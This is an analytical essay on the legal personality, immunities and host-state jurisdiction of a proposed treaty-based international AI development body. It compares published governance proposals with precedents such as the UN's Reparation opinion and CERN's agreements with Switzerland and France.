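# Legal personality, immunities and host-state jurisdiction of an international AI development body

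## What legal status an organisation created by states can have

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence call for states to create, by treaty, a joint organisation that trains and runs the most capable models itself. No such organisation exists. Such a body's most valuable possession would be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

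The organisation would need premises in some country, its host state, whose police, courts, safety inspectors and intelligence services would normally have authority over a building full of computers on national soil. Its staff would come from many countries, their home states, whose governments can normally summon, question and prosecute them. The organisation's legal status would determine how far it and its staff were exempt from that authority. States have been creating joint organisations since the nineteenth century, and the law on them is fairly well developed, but it has gaps that matter for a new body with few members.

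### Organisation, company, agency, joint venture

An international organisation is a body that states set up under a treaty or another instrument governed by international law, and that has a legal existence separate from theirs. This is roughly the definition in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) of the International Law Commission, the United Nations expert body that drafts and codifies international law. In a 2023 report for the Commission, its special rapporteur August Reinisch listed typical features, some of which he accepted a borderline case may lack: members that are mostly states, organs that can form a will of the organisation's own, and a common task, usually a public one. Two member states are enough, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2010 in a case about the river commission that Argentina and Uruguay share.

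A company is different because its founders register it under the law of one country, whose legislature and courts then have power over it. This is also true of a multinational. A national agency has no separate existence in international law. It is part of one government, which can instruct, reorganise or close it, and foreign partners who send money and scientists have only as much say as that government allows.

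A joint venture set up by several states under one country's company law is a company there, not an international organisation, even if governments own the shares. Reinisch's report records some hybrids. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is a company under Swiss law, but lawyers treat it as an international organisation because it performs public functions and a treaty endorsed its creation. By contrast, the satellite organisation Intelsat became a company when states privatised it.

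Founders of an AI developer could register a company far faster than they could ratify a treaty, but one country's law would control the company from the first day. A treaty would not have to exclude private firms, since the Commission's definition of an international organisation allows members that are not states, and the World Tourism Organization already admits companies as affiliate members.

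A treaty can give an organisation legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties, make agreements, own property and sue in its own name. Personality in international law allows it to conclude treaties and bring claims against governments, while personality in domestic law allows it to do things like sign a lease or buy electricity. Most organisations created by states have both.

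### The Bernadotte claim

The leading authority on international personality arose from the murders of Count Folke Bernadotte, the Swedish UN mediator in Palestine, and Colonel André Sérot, a French UN observer, by gunmen in Jerusalem on 17 September 1948. Bunche (1948), in *Cablegram dated 27 September 1948 from Ralph Bunche*, told the Security Council that the attack was planned and that it targeted the UN's authority as well as Bernadotte. The attack took place in territory controlled by Israel's provisional government. The Stern Gang, a militant Zionist group, later admitted responsibility, but according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stern Gang assassinates UN mediator Count Folke Bernadotte in 1948*, nobody was ever charged.

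Traditionally, a state claims for harm done to its own nationals, so Sweden could have claimed for Bernadotte. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding answer to a legal question. It asked whether the UN could bring an international claim against the responsible government for the damage to itself, and whether it could also claim for the damage to the victim and his family. It also asked how a claim for the victim and his family, if allowed, would fit with the rights of the victim's own country.

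The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, contains no clause on international personality. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice therefore inferred the UN's status from how its members had set it up and dealt with it. They had given the UN organs and special tasks, bound themselves to assist it and to carry out the decisions of its Security Council, and granted it legal capacity and immunities on their territory. The UN had also concluded agreements with its members, including a 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities, and the Court found it hard to see how such a convention could work unless both sides were persons in international law. It concluded that the UN was an international person, but added that this made it neither a state nor a "super-State".

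Legal personality meant that the UN could hold international rights, but the Court still had to decide which ones. While a state has all the rights that international law recognises, the Court held that an organisation has those that follow from its purposes and functions, as stated or implied in its founding documents. The UN needed the right to bring claims because it could not function if every claim required joint action by fifty-eight or more foreign ministries.

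The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself. They split eleven to four on whether it could also claim for damage to the victim, since nothing in the Charter mentions such claims. The majority relied on implied powers, which are powers an organisation must have to do its work although no text grants them. They reasoned that an official on a dangerous mission who had to look to his own government for protection might lose his independence from it. For the same reason, they held that the UN could claim even against the official's own home state. The Court left largely to goodwill and agreement how the UN's claim and the home state's claim should fit together, but added that nobody should have to pay for the same damage twice.

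This reasoning rests on an idea lawyers call functional necessity, which holds that an organisation gets the powers and immunities its tasks require, and no more. The idea justifies protection but also limits it, and both sides of most later disputes have invoked it.

### Would it work with nine members, or thirty?

Israel was not yet a member of the UN when the Court gave its opinion, so the judges had to decide whether a non-member state could deny that the organisation existed in law. They held that it could not, because fifty states, representing "the vast majority of the members of the international community", could create a body with "objective" personality, valid even for states that had not recognised it. The Court gave this point one sentence and cited no authority for it. The holding was not tested in practice, because Israel had joined the UN by the time it paid the organisation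 $54,628 in June 1950. The United Nations' *Letter dated 14 June 1950 from the Minister for Foreign Affairs* (1950) shows that Israel paid without accepting all of the UN's legal arguments.

Read literally, the Court's 1949 formula does not cover an AI developer with nine member states, or even thirty, which is less than a sixth of today's UN membership. Having the leading AI powers among the nine might not change this, because the Court referred to the international community of states, not to influence in a particular industry.

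On a more generous reading, an organisation's personality holds against non-members however few states founded it. The Court derived the UN's personality from its functions, not its size, and the Commission's 2011 definition sets no minimum membership. If two states can found an organisation with its own personality, it would be odd for that personality to exist only in relation to them. This seems the better view of where the law has been heading, but a hostile government would have a respectable argument against it, and an AI developer might well face such a government. If hackers working for a non-member stole the developer's model weights, that government could refuse to deal with the organisation and insist on hearing from each member separately.

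The small organisation's position is weaker on immunity, because a treaty creates no duties for states that stay out of it. A non-member might accept that the developer exists and still let its courts seize the developer's bank account. To prevent this, the developer would need a separate agreement with each non-member where it plans to rent computers or keep money. These agreements would also settle whether those states recognise the developer.

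### Powers limited by purpose

An organisation's powers come from its functions and are limited by them. In 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted to ask the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, in view of the effects on health and the environment. A UN specialised agency such as the WHO may put a question to the Court only if it arises within the scope of the agency's activities. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court held by eleven votes to three that the WHO's question did not, and refused to answer it.

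The Court found that the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution let the organisation study and prepare for the health effects of nuclear weapons, and take measures to protect people. But those effects are the same whether the use is lawful or unlawful, so the WHO did not need a ruling on legality to do its job. The Court based this on the principle of speciality. Unlike states, which have general competence, an organisation has only the powers its founders gave it to pursue their common purposes, and the subsidiary powers those purposes require. The Court added that questions of the use of force and disarmament belonged to the UN itself. On the same day, the Court did answer a similar question from the UN General Assembly.

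The Court rejected the argument by the WHO's supporters that a resolution passed by the proper majority must be valid, because a correct vote does not give an organisation a power it lacks. Settled practice that all the members accept can influence how a founding treaty is read, but a single contested resolution does not amount to such practice.

The International Court of Justice treats questions closer to an agency's own work differently. When the International Labour Organization asked whether one of its own conventions protects the right to strike, the Court accepted in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) that the question fell within the scope of the organisation's activities.

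A treaty mandate to build safe AI systems would imply the power to buy chips, hire staff and secure the model weights. It would probably not imply a power to inspect private laboratories or to pronounce on a member's military use of AI, and a majority of members could not create either power by vote. Founders who want the body to have these powers have to write them into the treaty.

### Three protections, and how an organisation gives them up

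People often say "immunity" for three different things.

Immunity from jurisdiction protects an organisation from being sued or tried in a country's courts. If a contractor sues over an unpaid bill for cooling equipment, the judge has to decline the case even if the claim is good.

Immunity from execution protects the organisation's property. Even if the contractor takes the bill to arbitration instead and wins, it cannot send a bailiff to freeze the organisation's account or seize its servers.

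Inviolability means that officials may not enter the organisation's premises, or search or take its archives, without its consent. Even police with a valid warrant for an employee's laptop need that consent to enter.

None of the three cancels the law. The bill is still due and the employee may still have committed a crime, but the host state loses its usual means of enforcement.

An organisation can waive an immunity in a particular case. The organisation makes that decision, not the employee or the host state, and the waiver normally has to be express. Waiving one immunity does not waive another. Under the UN's 1946 convention, agreeing to be sued never extends to execution of the judgment, so a claimant may win in court and still be unable to collect.

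This can leave people with no remedy, a problem the International Law Commission has been working on. In May 2026 it adopted on first reading draft guidelines on organisations' disputes (University of Vienna, *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties*, 2026). *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (Fife, 2026) describes how the drafters reached the text. They tied immunity to an organisation's "independent and effective" functioning, and dropped the word "jurisdictional" so that the guideline would also cover enforcement. They imposed no duty to waive immunity, but an organisation should offer people with claims against it a reasonable alternative to the national courts, such as arbitration or a staff tribunal. The drafters disagreed over whether states "should" or "shall" respect immunity, and settled on "is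 to be respected". They left it to the commentary to address whether custom alone, without a treaty, obliges states to grant immunity.

### Where the protections are written down

Since custom is so uncertain a support, founders put immunities in writing, usually at three levels.

The founding treaty creates the organisation and binds every member. It often covers legal status in a short general clause, which a longer convention then fills out. Without a treaty or an equivalent instrument, the body is a company or an agency, not an international organisation. If the treaty does not cover immunities, the organisation must argue for them from custom and functional necessity.

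The headquarters agreement is a treaty between the organisation and a host state. It sets out how general promises apply locally, including which buildings and taxes they cover, who gets visas, and what the police do in an emergency. An organisation with sites in two countries needs terms with both, as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has with France and Switzerland. Zieliński (2017), in *European Agencies' Headquarters Agreements*, reports that the European Union's institutions want every EU agency to conclude one before it starts operating. A host has much less reason to offer generous terms once the staff have moved in. By the European Commission's count, seven agencies still had no proper agreement.

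Finally, a national statute brings the promises into the law that local judges apply. In some countries a treaty does this by itself. In others, such as the United Kingdom, a court cannot apply a treaty until parliament has legislated, so the host state could owe the organisation immunity under international law while its own judges had no basis for granting it. The organisation would then have a good claim against the government, but bailiffs could still seize its servers. The American statute defines an international organisation as one in which the United States takes part, so a developer without American membership would not qualify. *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* later tested how much protection the statute gives to organisations that do.

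Gaps in an organisation's legal status can last for years. According to Zieliński, EU governments took decisions in 2001 and 2004 on the immunities of staff at the EU's defence agency, satellite centre and institute for security studies, but these decisions were still not in force in 2017.

A treaty for an international AI developer would have to answer four questions at all three levels, and existing organisations have had disputes over each of them. Who may enter its sites, or seize its property and its weights? Whose law applies inside, on matters such as safety, labour and data? Who can compel its staff to talk, hand something over or return home? Who pays when it cannot meet its debts or when it does harm?

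## What proposals for an international AI developer say about its legal status

Researchers have published several detailed plans for an international AI developer. The plans cover membership, finance and voting much more fully than legal status, so readers have to infer most of the legal design from what they say on other subjects.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early proposal for a treaty body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost all the work people can do. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, includes a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues,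 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a design for a European laboratory. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies that could not reach the frontier of AI alone. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against creating a new public body and prefers a company that investors all over the world can buy into.

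| Proposal | Legal form | Sites | Rights in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Treaty body | One secure site in a neutral country, such as Singapore | Not stated |
| Forethought | Treaty body that hires companies | Half the computing in the United States, half in other founding states | The organisation owns them |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Joint undertaking under EU law | A central hub for staff, plus computing hubs | The organisation licenses them to trusted companies |
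| Abecassis and colleagues | "Partnership", form left open | A few core facilities, places left open | Founding members decide later |
| Bostrom | Company under one country's law | Data centres in several countries | The company owns them |

Three of the four plans for a public body do not discuss immunities anywhere. Petropoulos and colleagues do not raise them in their chapter on legal form.

### Treaty body, EU body, or a choice for later

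Hausenloy and colleagues propose that states create a consortium by treaty, perhaps starting with the United States and China, and ban anyone outside it from training models with more than a set amount of computing. They leave aside the legislation this would require and concentrate on safety and secrecy. The site would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Scientists who broke their confidentiality agreements could go to prison, and non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after leaving.

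Both sanctions need a state to enforce them. International organisations normally have no criminal courts or prisons, so a state would have to make the leak a crime and prosecute it. If Singapore did so, the organisation would probably have to waive immunities to give the court its documents and witnesses, and the trial might expose the secret. If the scientist had already flown home, prosecution would depend on the home state, whose government might be the one that wanted the secret. The non-compete clauses are even weaker, because courts in some places, including California, refuse to enforce most of them.

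The European plan uses CERN's name but rejects its legal form. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted a body that could hire at competitive salaries, take public and private money, sell products, admit non-EU countries as full members and start quickly. They commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare six existing models. The comparison favoured a joint undertaking, a type of body the EU can create for research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Petropoulos and colleagues rejected an intergovernmental organisation like CERN mainly because treaties take too long. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys and runs European supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed.

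In the terms of the previous section, a joint undertaking is closer to an agency than to an international organisation, although it belongs to the EU rather than to one government. It settles much of what the other plans leave open, because the EU has a protocol on its own privileges and immunities, and the regulations that create joint undertakings extend it to them. But the protocol binds only EU member states. Petropoulos and colleagues want the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada among the first members, and a computing hub in any of them would need a separate agreement before it had any protection. These countries would also have had no vote on the body's founding law, which the EU could amend or repeal without them, so it is hard to see how they could be full members.

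Abecassis and colleagues do not choose a legal form for the partnership, to avoid "preempting the sovereign choices of founding members". They cite CERN, Airbus, ITER (the fusion project), Intelsat and the Human Genome Project as precedents, but these have little in common legally. CERN and ITER are treaty organisations, Airbus is a company, and the Human Genome Project was a programme that national agencies and charities coordinated without a joint legal body. A partnership modelled on the Human Genome Project could start at once, but it could not own model weights or have immunities because it would not be a legal entity. Each member's data centre would stay under that member's law. Abecassis and colleagues also accept that the partnership might begin by renting computers, though they warn against relying on ones that are in non-member states or foreign-owned. A rented data centre would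 not count as the partnership's premises unless a treaty or host agreement treated it that way.

### A host state with 52 per cent of the votes

Forethought's draft is the only one of these plans written as a treaty. It names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States gets 52% of the equity, and the other eight get 15% between them. Another 10% is for all countries that follow the rules, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies and individuals who buy shares get no vote.

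Under the draft, members could use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model only with the organisation's approval and oversight, and the organisation could change that threshold. Because the treaty itself grants these powers, the principle of speciality would not prevent the organisation from exercising them. But the draft has no article on legal personality, a seat, a host state, immunities or inviolability. Forethought presents the text as work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong, so the omission is probably not a decision against immunities.

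A clause on legal status can be very short. OPCW's *禁止化学武器组织与[协定国]关于禁止化学武器组织特权和豁免的协定*, a template agreement between the chemical weapons watchdog and a member state, recites the provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention that it is based on. One gives the organisation, on every member's territory, the legal capacity and immunities that its functions require. Another does the same for its staff and for members' delegates, and a third leaves the details to separate agreements. The International Criminal Court has a longer instrument, an agreement on its privileges and immunities with separate articles on its legal personality and the inviolability of its premises.

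Even without the short clause, the developer could probably establish its legal personality. The draft creates "a new intergovernmental organisation" that owns property, makes contracts and takes decisions by vote, and the International Court of Justice inferred the UN's personality from similar features. An opponent could reply that a body has no will of its own if one state decides most questions. Weighted voting is common, but no state has a majority at the World Bank, for example.

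Immunity is the larger problem, because the organisation would have to argue for it separately in the courts of each country where it had computers. In Britain and the United States, the outcome would depend on national statutes. No member would have promised to keep its police out of the organisation's data centres, so a search with a valid warrant would not breach the treaty.

The voting rules would limit the protection gained by adding an immunities article. The draft lists the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, such as releasing model weights, choosing the contractor and amending the treaty. Signing a headquarters agreement and waiving an immunity are not on the list, so both would need only a simple majority, which the United States has. The United States could therefore control the organisation's position as well as its own when they negotiated terms for the half of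 the organisation's computing that is on American soil. If American agents later wanted to search one of those sites, the United States could use its votes to consent on the organisation's behalf.

The two-thirds rule could also let the United States amend the treaty alone. If companies bought the whole 23% set aside for later investors, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes. The main part of Forethought's note also requires major decisions to have the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the treaty text omits this condition. If the treaty included it and listed waivers and host agreements as major decisions, the other founders would have a real say over the site.

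### Locks in place of law

Forethought proposes two technical safeguards against the danger that the United States might take over the data centres once they had produced AGI. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The international organisation would also, "if technically feasible", encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

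These measures partly substitute for inviolability, which makes it unlawful for the host state to seize the weights. A state willing to break a treaty may still be unable to decrypt the weights, which would make seizing them useless. But the draft treaty includes neither measure. The United States could order the operator of a data centre on its territory to remove the switch. The operator would have no legal ground to refuse, and the other members could not complain of a breach.

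Splitting the weights protects a model in storage better than one in use. Chips need the weights in usable form to train or run a model, so the parts would have to be combined in some data centre, perhaps an American one half of the time. Special hardware can hide data from the people who operate it, but it would have to withstand a government with physical possession of the machines. Four founders that refused to cooperate, or lost their parts, could also lock the organisation out of its own model. Each part would be within reach of the courts of the state that held it. The European Central Bank's dispute with Slovenia has some bearing on whether a fragment of encrypted numbers counts as an archive and is therefore inviolable.

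### The contractor gap

Under the Forethought draft, the organisation would hire one or more companies to build AI instead of using its own staff. The note gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. This is a sensible way to start quickly, because the companies already have the engineers, code and experience, but it would also remove much of the legal protection that a treaty could provide.

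An organisation's immunities cover the organisation itself, its premises, property and officials. A contractor is a separate company under national law, so its offices are not the organisation's premises, its employees are not international officials, and its servers and emails belong to the contractor. A court can order it to produce documents, and police can search its building. If it goes bankrupt, a national court decides what happens to its assets.

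Governments also have special powers over companies that do sensitive work. Bostrom lists the powers of the United States, which can place its own employees in a defence contractor's plant, grant or refuse security clearances, and limit what the firm shares with foreigners. Under the Defense Production Act, it can require companies to disclose what they can produce and to put government orders first. If it applied the limits on sharing with foreigners to an AI contractor, it could forbid the firm to show its work to the organisation's own Japanese or German officials.

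Careful drafting would close part of the gap. The UN's 1946 convention protects UN property "wherever located and by whomsoever held". Forethought's draft already gives the organisation ownership of the models, so if its treaty used similar words, the organisation could argue that weights on a contractor's server were its property and beyond a court's reach. But these words would not cover what the contractor's engineers know, or the methods and code the contractor brought with it. Abecassis and colleagues point out that leading AI laboratories rely on trade secrets much more than on patents. A government that could question the engineers and copy their notes might learn enough to train a similar model without obtaining the weights.

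The gap can also arise after development ends. Petropoulos and colleagues want their laboratory to license its unpublished models to trusted companies, and not to run models for customers itself. A company that runs a model on its own computers needs a copy of the weights, so each licence would put a copy under some country's ordinary law, whatever protection the laboratory had.

Founders could hire engineers directly instead of using contractors, as Hausenloy and colleagues seem to intend, but public bodies struggle to recruit them. EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, which it attributed partly to the difficulty of finding rare specialists. A middle course would be to let contractors' employees work only on the organisation's premises and machines, under agreements that treat them as its staff for legal purposes. Members could also promise in the treaty not to use their powers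 over companies to gain access to the project's work. Neither Forethought's draft nor the other plans include such terms.

### A company instead

Bostrom accepts national jurisdiction. In his main example, "AGI Corp" is legally based in the United States and sells shares to people and governments everywhere, including rivals such as China. Some classes of shares could carry many more votes than others, and each country's stake might be capped at, say, 20%. American law would apply in full, and the US government could vet the company's engineers, block unsafe products and stop the development of more advanced models.

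Bostrom argues that property law is old, familiar and backed by powerful people, so it may hold up better under pressure than a new institution. A company could also start without a treaty, though states could add one later. The obvious danger is that the American government would take the company over. To deter this, Bostrom would place some data centres, patents and model weights abroad and have the government promise not to nationalise the company. The company could also install remote switches. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending signed messages. A large enough group could therefore stop the company, but no single country could.

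Bostrom's design relies on nearly the opposite of immunity. He counts it as an advantage that other governments could, as a last resort, seize the company's assets on their territory if the United States broke its word. A treaty that made those assets immune would remove this threat. Without immunity, each host state's power to seize the assets it hosts deters the others, which may be useful if nobody trusts the treaty. This deterrent is weaker if the most valuable assets are all in one country, or if a state can get what it needs by copying the weights once.

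Property rights also give some members too little protection. The US constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and a fair price might satisfy shareholders who invested for profit. But a government that bought shares to influence how the world's most capable AI behaves would still lose its influence. Taxes are another difference, because a company's profits are taxed mainly where it is incorporated, and Bostrom concedes that other countries might prefer an Intelsat-like body for this reason.

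His strongest objection to a treaty body is that staff from all over the world, "perhaps operating under the umbrella of various diplomatic protections", would make espionage harder to prevent. This is a fair objection to copying the terms of a physics laboratory. It applies less to immunity itself, since founders can limit staff immunity to official acts and the organisation can waive it for a suspected spy, though the host state would still depend on the organisation to grant that waiver.

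### The treaty body that exists

States have agreed to create one treaty organisation for AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization, although it is not a developer. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), the agreement describes the body as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed as founding members. The United States was not among them.

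*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European standards project in China, describes a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Neither account mentions clauses on legal personality, immunities or entry into force, but a summary could easily omit them. The label alone suggests a body with its own legal personality, and because the seat is in Shanghai, China would be the other party to any headquarters agreement.

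China's legislature approved the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 6 November 2026, the date on Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, that China was the first state to ratify, and that the organisation had 38 founding members and was still being set up. Signing a treaty that requires ratification does not usually bind a state to it, so most of the 38 had probably not yet taken on its obligations.

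This timetable partly supports Petropoulos and colleagues' claim that treaties are too slow. The organisation went from proposal to signature in under a year, which is quicker than they feared, but after more than fifteen months it was still being set up. EuroHPC took ten months to start work. The organisation's task was also easier than an AI developer's would be, because its members did not have to agree on who pays for data centres or who holds the model weights.

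The organisation's work is coordination. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. SESEC adds training, joint research and help for developing countries. Joint research might stretch to a small shared model, but the list is hard to read as a mandate to train and run the most advanced systems. A majority vote could not add that power, so members would probably have to amend the agreement to make the organisation a developer. China, which proposed and hosts the organisation, would then be the host state of its model weights.

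## CERN: one laboratory on the territory of two countries

Several of the plans for an AI developer take CERN as a model, mostly for the way its members pool money and scientists. The plans have no equivalent of CERN's agreements with its host states, which negotiators have revised and extended for seventy years. Twelve European countries founded the laboratory by a convention of 1953, and building began the next year on 40 hectares of Swiss land beside the French border. CERN later expanded into France. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, is a ring 27 kilometres long that runs under both countries.

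CERN does no military work and publishes its results, as Taittinger (1972) told the French Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*. It has few secrets to keep, so it is better evidence on how police, safety inspectors and labour law work at an international site than on how well such a site keeps secrets from its host states.

### What Switzerland promised in 1955

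CERN's status in Switzerland rests on its 1955 headquarters agreement with the Swiss Federal Council, the *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche*. Article 3 makes CERN's land and buildings inviolable, and only the Director-General or an authorised representative can consent to entry. Article 4 gives the same protection to CERN's archives and all documents it owns or holds.

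Article 6 grants immunity from jurisdiction and execution. Only CERN's Council, where the member states sit, or someone the Council authorises can waive CERN's immunity from legal action. Swiss authorities may not search, requisition, confiscate, expropriate or otherwise interfere with its property. Governments can normally take private property for a public purpose if they pay for it, so the ban on expropriation gives CERN more protection than a company would have. A host state could not force an AI developer with the same protection to sell its computers in a crisis.

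As under the UN's 1946 convention, these protections apply wherever the property is and whoever holds it, but they bind only Switzerland.

Under Article 18, Swiss members of CERN's staff owe Switzerland military service, but staff of other nationalities do not. CERN gives the government a list of its Swiss staff, and the two sides agree on a short list of people who are exempt because of their work. If Switzerland mobilises, the Director-General can ask the government to defer the call-up of others, but it can refuse. An AI developer that recruited heavily in its host state could lose engineers to a call-up during a crisis, when the host most wanted their skills.

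The agreement also protects Switzerland. Switzerland bears no international responsibility for what CERN does on Swiss territory (Article 25), and CERN must cooperate with the Swiss authorities to prevent abuse of its immunities (Article 23). Article 26 lets the Swiss government take precautions for the country's security regardless of the agreement's other provisions.

Under Article 28, either CERN or the government can take a dispute about the agreement to three arbitrators. Each side names one, and those two choose the chair. If they cannot agree, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses the chair. Under Article 30, either side can ask for a revision and, if the talks fail, end the agreement on two years' notice.

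### France and the other member states

France signed its own agreement with CERN in 1965, when it leased the laboratory another 40 hectares for a token rent. That agreement covered only the leased land. By 1972 CERN was building a much larger accelerator, mostly under French soil, and the two sides revised the agreement to apply to the whole of France. According to Taittinger, one aim was to remove awkward differences from the Swiss terms.

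Some differences remained between the French and Swiss agreements. The French one makes only CERN's buildings, fenced land and underground installations inviolable, while the Swiss one covers its land whether or not it is fenced. This probably matters little to CERN, whose tunnel runs 40 metres under fields, but it could matter more for a data centre, because cables, substations and cooling plant are often outside the main fence. The French agreement also expressly gives CERN the power to make internal rules for its whole site. In the security clause, Article XXII, France keeps the right to take useful "measures", a broader word than the Swiss "precautions".

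For its first fifty years, CERN had no general international status outside its two host states. The European Space Agency already had such status in all its member states, according to CERN Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004). CERN's members adopted a protocol in 2004 to give it such status, and nine signed it that March. The protocol needed twelve ratifications to take effect. The United Kingdom ratified it only in January 2007, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities of the European Organisation for Nuclear* (2007).

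The 2004 protocol is more modern than the host agreements. Under Article 3, if a fire or other disaster needs prompt action and officials cannot practicably ask for the Director-General's consent, they may treat it as given. The protocol also protects documents "in whatever form", which makes it easier to argue that it covers computer files. But the host agreements prevail wherever they conflict with it, so the protocol cannot override them in the two countries where CERN keeps nearly everything it owns.

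### A border through the site

France and Switzerland also needed an agreement with each other. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), Swiss law applies on the Swiss part of the site and French law on the French part, except where their agreements with CERN provide otherwise. Each country's authorities may act only on their own side, and must respect CERN's rights there.

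Under this rule alone, suspects could escape police by crossing the border, so an annex, which the two governments rewrote in 2017, lets police cross it inside the site. Suppose someone steals a visitor's laptop in a Swiss building and walks to the French side. In an urgent case, Swiss police may follow, arrest the suspect and seize the laptop. They must tell the French authorities immediately and hand both over to French officers, who can hold the suspect for 48 hours while Switzerland prepares an extradition request. Swiss law governs what the Swiss officers do in France, and they may use their weapons only in self-defence.

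If the suspect is French, a French court tries the case under French law, even though the theft happened in Switzerland. Likewise, a Swiss court tries a Swiss suspect under Swiss law for a theft on the French side. The rule does not cover other nationalities, so Switzerland would have to ask France to extradite an Italian suspect.

Although police may cross the border, CERN's premises are inviolable and they still need the Director-General's consent to enter. CERN promised in 1965 not to shelter people wanted by the courts, which makes a refusal hard to justify. CERN's own property is also immune, so police who suspected an employee of passing on secrets could seize the employee's phone but would need CERN to hand over its servers.

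The convention bars CERN from building above ground within ten metres of a marked stretch of the border on the French side, or two metres on the Swiss side, unless both governments agree. Swiss planning law also applies to what CERN builds in Switzerland. In its *Message concernant la modification de la loi fédérale*, the Swiss Federal Council (2024) proposed a federal land-use plan and an approval procedure, which it intends to use for CERN's buildings. A country hosting an international AI body could respect all the body's immunities and still delay the expansion of a data centre by withholding permission.

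Finally, the convention depends on both host agreements. If either government or CERN ends one of them, the convention ends on the same day.

### One contract, two labour laws

CERN's own employees work under staff rules that CERN writes. Its contractors' guards, cleaners and technicians work under national law, which differs across the border. Bataille (2013) explained the problem to the French National Assembly in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*. In France overtime normally starts after 35 hours a week. In Switzerland it starts when employees exceed their contractual hours, or a limit of 45 or 50 hours depending on the job. French workers get at least five weeks of paid leave and Swiss workers four. CERN spent 122 million Swiss francs on services in 2011, so these differences affected hundreds of jobs, perhaps thousands.

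If a firm had 30 cleaners at CERN on 42-hour weekly contracts, 20 in Swiss buildings and 10 in French ones, the old rule would have counted seven of those hours as overtime for the 10 on the French side and given them an extra week of leave. The other 20 would have done the same work without either benefit. Moving a cleaner across the site could have changed the cleaner's rights.

Since 2014, one country's law has covered the main terms of such a contract. CERN works out in advance where most of the service will take place and tells the bidders which law will apply. It must use objective figures, and for each contract it chooses the measure that fits best, such as the number of workplaces, the floor area or the hours of service. In this example CERN would probably count workplaces and announce Swiss law. Swiss rules on hours, leave, minimum pay, safety and discrimination would then cover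 all 30 cleaners until the contract ended, including any renewals. The 10 on the French side would lose their overtime and might lose a week of leave. They would probably be paid more, because by Bataille's figures the median Swiss wage was about three times the French one.

The old territorial rule still governs hiring, dismissal, staff representation and residence permits. A subcontractor that works only on the French side remains under French law. Swiss labour inspectors may visit the French side to check that a firm subject to Swiss law is following it, and Switzerland prosecutes the firm if it is not.

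CERN first complained in 1994, the governments signed an agreement in 2010, and the new rule took effect in January 2014. The process was slow partly because France, as an EU member, needed the European Commission's approval. The negotiators copied their list of topics from the EU's directive on posted workers so that the agreement would fit EU law. Geneva's trade unions would have preferred a single special labour law for the whole site, but the governments did not write one.

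An AI developer should expect the same problem with its contractors, and on a larger scale, because two hosts may also differ on data protection, the vetting of security staff and similar matters. It should also check what each host can lawfully concede, because an EU member cannot exempt a data centre from EU rules just by signing an agreement with the developer.

### Safety rules that CERN writes itself

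CERN's accelerators produce radiation, which France and Switzerland used to supervise separately. CERN had agreements with France from 1972 and 2000 and with Switzerland from 1993, so different rules applied to different parts of the same machine.

Roy (2007), a CERN safety officer, described how the French system worked for the Large Hadron Collider. CERN wrote an 832-page safety report and 135 pages of operating rules. Experts working for the French nuclear regulator examined them for more than two years, exchanging 300 pages of questions and answers with CERN by fax. The two sides were legally equals, because CERN was not one of France's licensed nuclear installations, but in practice the process looked much like licensing. Roy complained that people still asked too often what the French licensing rules required, and he advised international organisations never to accept a national licensing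 scheme.

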